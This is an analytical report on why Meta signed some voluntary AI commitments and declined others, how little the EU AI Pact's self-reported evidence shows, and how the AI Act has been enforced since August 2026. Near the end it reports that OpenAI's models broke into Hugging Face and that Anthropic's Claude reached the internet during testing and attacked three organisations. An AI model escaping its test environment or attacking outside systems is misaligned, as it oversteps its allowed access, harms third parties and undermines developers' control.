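| Benefit to the signer | Publicity and early preparation | A recognised way to show compliance across the EU |
| Cost of staying out | No legal cost | Having to justify other methods, and probably more questions from authorities |

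Meta signed the stricter text but not the looser one, so it evidently did not need vague wording to sign. The legal benefit of signing explains part of the change. In 2024 Meta would have gained very little from a signature, but by July 2026 it had to mark its content anyway, and signing gave it an accepted way to show that it did.

Legal protection cannot fully explain why Meta signed the labelling code, because the general-purpose AI code offered the same kind of benefit and the maximum fines are the same. If legal protection had been enough, Meta would have had good reason to sign both codes by August 2026.

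Meta probably signed one code and not the other because of their content. It was already labelling images, video and audio, and it was working on common technical standards with other companies. Section 1 of the labelling code still required more, since a research demo is not a public detection tool and Meta's 2024 labels did not cover text. But the code did not require Meta to give outside evaluators access to its models or to change how it collects training data. Existing practice cannot explain the change by itself, because Meta was already labelling content when it turned down the Pact. Existing practice and the legal benefit together do fit all three decisions, because Meta signed the only text that offered legal protection for work close to what it was already doing.

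Other explanations are conjecture. Meta may have wanted better relations with the Commission, which on 10 July 2026 had preliminarily found that the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram broke another EU law, the Digital Services Act. It may also have wanted to avoid being the only large developer outside the labelling code, though similar isolation had not led it to sign the general-purpose AI code. Reinisch's post does not mention that code or the Pact.

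## What signing changed

The European Commission published its account of the Pact's first year, *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe*, on 15 December 2025. It reported that more than 230 companies had made pledges by then, that 3,265 organisations belonged to the Pact as a whole, and that the AI Office had received 105 reports from signatories. The Commission wrote that all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the three core commitments and that more than half had gone further, for example by strengthening human oversight.

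Of the signatories, 63% come from the EU, 23% from the United States and 14% from elsewhere. Software and IT services companies make up more than half. Some 63% both provide and deploy AI systems, 18% only deploy them and 14% only provide them. The remaining 5% fit none of these categories, according to a note in the European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, although the pledges are meant for providers and deployers.

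### How much the reports can tell

Of the 230 signatories, 105 had reported, but not all the others had missed a deadline. Each company reports twelve months after it joins, so one that signed in March 2025 had until March 2026. The early list had 125 names. If all 105 reports came from those companies, 84% of them had reported. The true rate among companies whose reports were due was probably a little lower, because some others had joined later in 2024 and some of the 105 may have reported early.

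The claim about all signatories is harder to account for, because fewer than half had reported. The Commission must have learned about the rest in some other way, or made an assumption about them. "Initiated internal processes" is also a weak standard, since a company could arguably meet it by putting its AI strategy on a meeting agenda.

The claim that more than half of signatories went further may not describe results either, because more than half of the first signatories had already chosen optional pledges when they signed. The Commission's two pages also give different examples of the extra work. One lists human oversight, risk mitigation and transparency. The other lists free AI literacy training, help for start-ups and the reuse of companies' existing GDPR procedures. None of these has much to do with the optional pledges.

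Signatories described awareness campaigns, tailored training and guidelines for everyday use of AI, and some of this material went into a public repository of AI literacy practices. But the Commission does not say how many companies finished mapping their high-risk systems, or how many they found. It also does not name or quote any company's report, so outsiders have to rely on its summary of what companies wrote about themselves.

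### What companies would have done anyway

Even complete and honest reports would not show what signing changed, because companies choose whether to sign. Those that signed may already have differed from those that didn't, which researchers call a selection problem.

Suppose 100 recruitment firms use software to rank job applicants. Forty of them have compliance teams that already plan to list the firm's high-risk systems next year. These forty sign the Pact because it requires almost no extra work, and the other sixty don't sign. A year later, every signatory has a list and none of the other firms does. The signatories would have made their lists anyway, so signing caused none of the difference between the two groups.

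The Commission's account does not compare signatories with companies that stayed out. The best comparison group would probably have been the companies that showed interest before September 2024 but never signed. They would resemble the signatories more closely than companies that had never heard of the Pact, though they may still differ from the signatories because they chose not to sign.

It is hard to tell how much signing the Pact changed companies' work on AI literacy. The Commission reports "strong progress", but AI literacy was also the only core commitment that became law during the year, so signatories would have had to run much of the training anyway.

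Some evidence suggests that signing had an effect. The European Commission says that many participants widened their plans or brought them forward, often after talking to other companies, and that larger companies shared tools and expertise with smaller ones. A start-up that receives a ready-made method for mapping its AI systems may well do the work sooner. But companies could also get help without pledging anything, through the Pact's open network, whose seven webinars attracted more than 36,000 views.

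### Signatories' feedback on the law

Signatories also commented to the European Commission on the cost of complying with the Act, said it was hard to see how the Act fitted with other laws, and asked for timely standards and guidance. According to the Commission, this feedback contributed to its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026.

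The evidence does not show that the signatories, which had promised to comply early, caused the delay. The Commission does not say which amendments their feedback influenced. Late standards were one of the signatories' complaints and one of the lawmakers' reasons for the postponement, but the Commission hardly needed the Pact to learn about them. Dozens of large European companies had also publicly asked it to pause the Act.

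### Evidence from other voluntary commitments

Researchers have examined some other AI commitments much more closely. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises that 15 of them made to the White House in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. The promises included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights from theft and marking AI-generated images and sound.

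The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws. A company got a point only if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

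The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. Meta scored 66.7%, level with Amazon in fifth place.

Companies scored highest on marking content, with an average of 83.9% among the eight that make image or audio models, and lowest on protecting model weights, with an overall average of 17%. (The paper elsewhere gives 22.9%, which cannot be right if, as the researchers also report, eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7%.) Meta scored zero on protecting weights but got full marks for marking content, so it was already doing well in 2024 in the area covered by the labelling code it signed in 2026.

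A company could score low without breaking its commitments, because only one of the eight was about public reporting and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. The study also has the same selection problem as the Pact, since it includes only companies that signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

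They recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, to help show whether the commitment changed what the companies did. The Pact partly meets this recommendation. The Commission, unlike the White House, asked for a report, but it has published only a summary.

The evidence on the Seoul commitments is similarly mixed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the level of risk they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model reached it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twenty companies, including Meta, eventually signed, and that eight of them had still not published a framework.

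This is roughly consistent with the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which counts at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. So about 60% of the signatories had kept the easiest promise to check.

The content of the frameworks is weaker. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 of them on 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks, and the scores were low. The researchers accept that this may be natural in a young field, but they found many commitments too vague to check whether a company had kept them. The Pact's "best efforts" wording is vague in the same way.

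There is less evidence on the general-purpose AI code. In July 2026, OpenAI outlined how its practices match the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but this is again a company's description of itself. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties on model providers rest on self-declarations. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, for example about their computing power use and test results.

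### Meta's record

Meta had signed voluntary AI commitments before it declined the Pact, and it has signed others since.

| Date | Commitment | Main content | Meta's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Testing, security, marking of content | Signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Safety frameworks and limits on risk | Signed |
| September 2024 | AI Pact | Early preparation for the AI Act | Did not sign |
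| July 2025 | General-purpose AI code | Transparency, copyright, safety | Refused |
| July 2026 | Labelling code | Marking and labelling of AI-generated content | Signed Section 1 |
| September 2026 | White House safety commitment | Safety measures, including independent audits | Signed |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Evaluation, accountability, incident reporting | Did not sign |

In Seoul, Meta promised to hold back a model if it could not make the risks tolerable. Yet four months later it declined to sign the Pact, whose core commitments were a strategy, a list of systems and staff training. In 2025 Meta also refused to sign the general-purpose AI code, whose safety chapter contains a promise similar to the one in Seoul. The main difference is that the AI Office can check whether the code's signatories keep that promise.

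Meta signed the European labelling code, and in June 2026 it was the only major American developer that had not agreed to voluntary federal reviews of its models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*. Meta has therefore not simply accepted American commitments and rejected European ones.

The Paris Call is the most recent text that Meta did not sign. It was agreed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the full text. Developers of the most advanced models promise to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to be able to shut their models down, even during training. But the text sets no common limits on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

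The Dutch government lists nine companies as signatories and Stanciuc counts ten, but neither source includes Meta or Google. Google, however, had signed the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments, the Pact and both European codes. One missing signature is therefore weak evidence that a company opposes voluntary commitments, or European ones.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models and restrict access to the EU market, whether or not the providers have signed (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

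The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed them to Euractiv but did not name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October she said only that they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

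Meta may well have received one. The Commission had said that companies outside the code might face more such requests, but without a list of recipients, outsiders can't tell whether they have.

The publicly known cases involve two companies that signed the code. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, said on 11 September that it was time for the providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

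Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report. By November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

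The Act may not cover the two incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains. Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that this puts them out of the Commission's reach. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the cases as the first test of the Act's enforcement.

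Signing the code has not protected OpenAI and Anthropic from scrutiny. It did not prevent the incidents either, although signatories promise to assess the risks of cyberattacks and of losing control of a model. But two investigations of signatories would not show that signing makes a company less safe, or that Meta's models are safer. OpenAI and Anthropic develop some of the most capable models and disclosed the incidents themselves. The Commission would have less to ask a company that had weaker models or did not disclose incidents. If the investigations ended in fines, they could provide the first evidence of whether signing reduces a fine.

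The investigations that Bloomberg reported do not concern Meta, but Meta's AI products now have a stricter supervisor. The Digital Omnibus made the Commission the sole supervisor of AI systems built into very large online platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram, and of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. In October the Commission published draft rules for these cases, which would apply to Meta whatever it signs. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine, but that six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.
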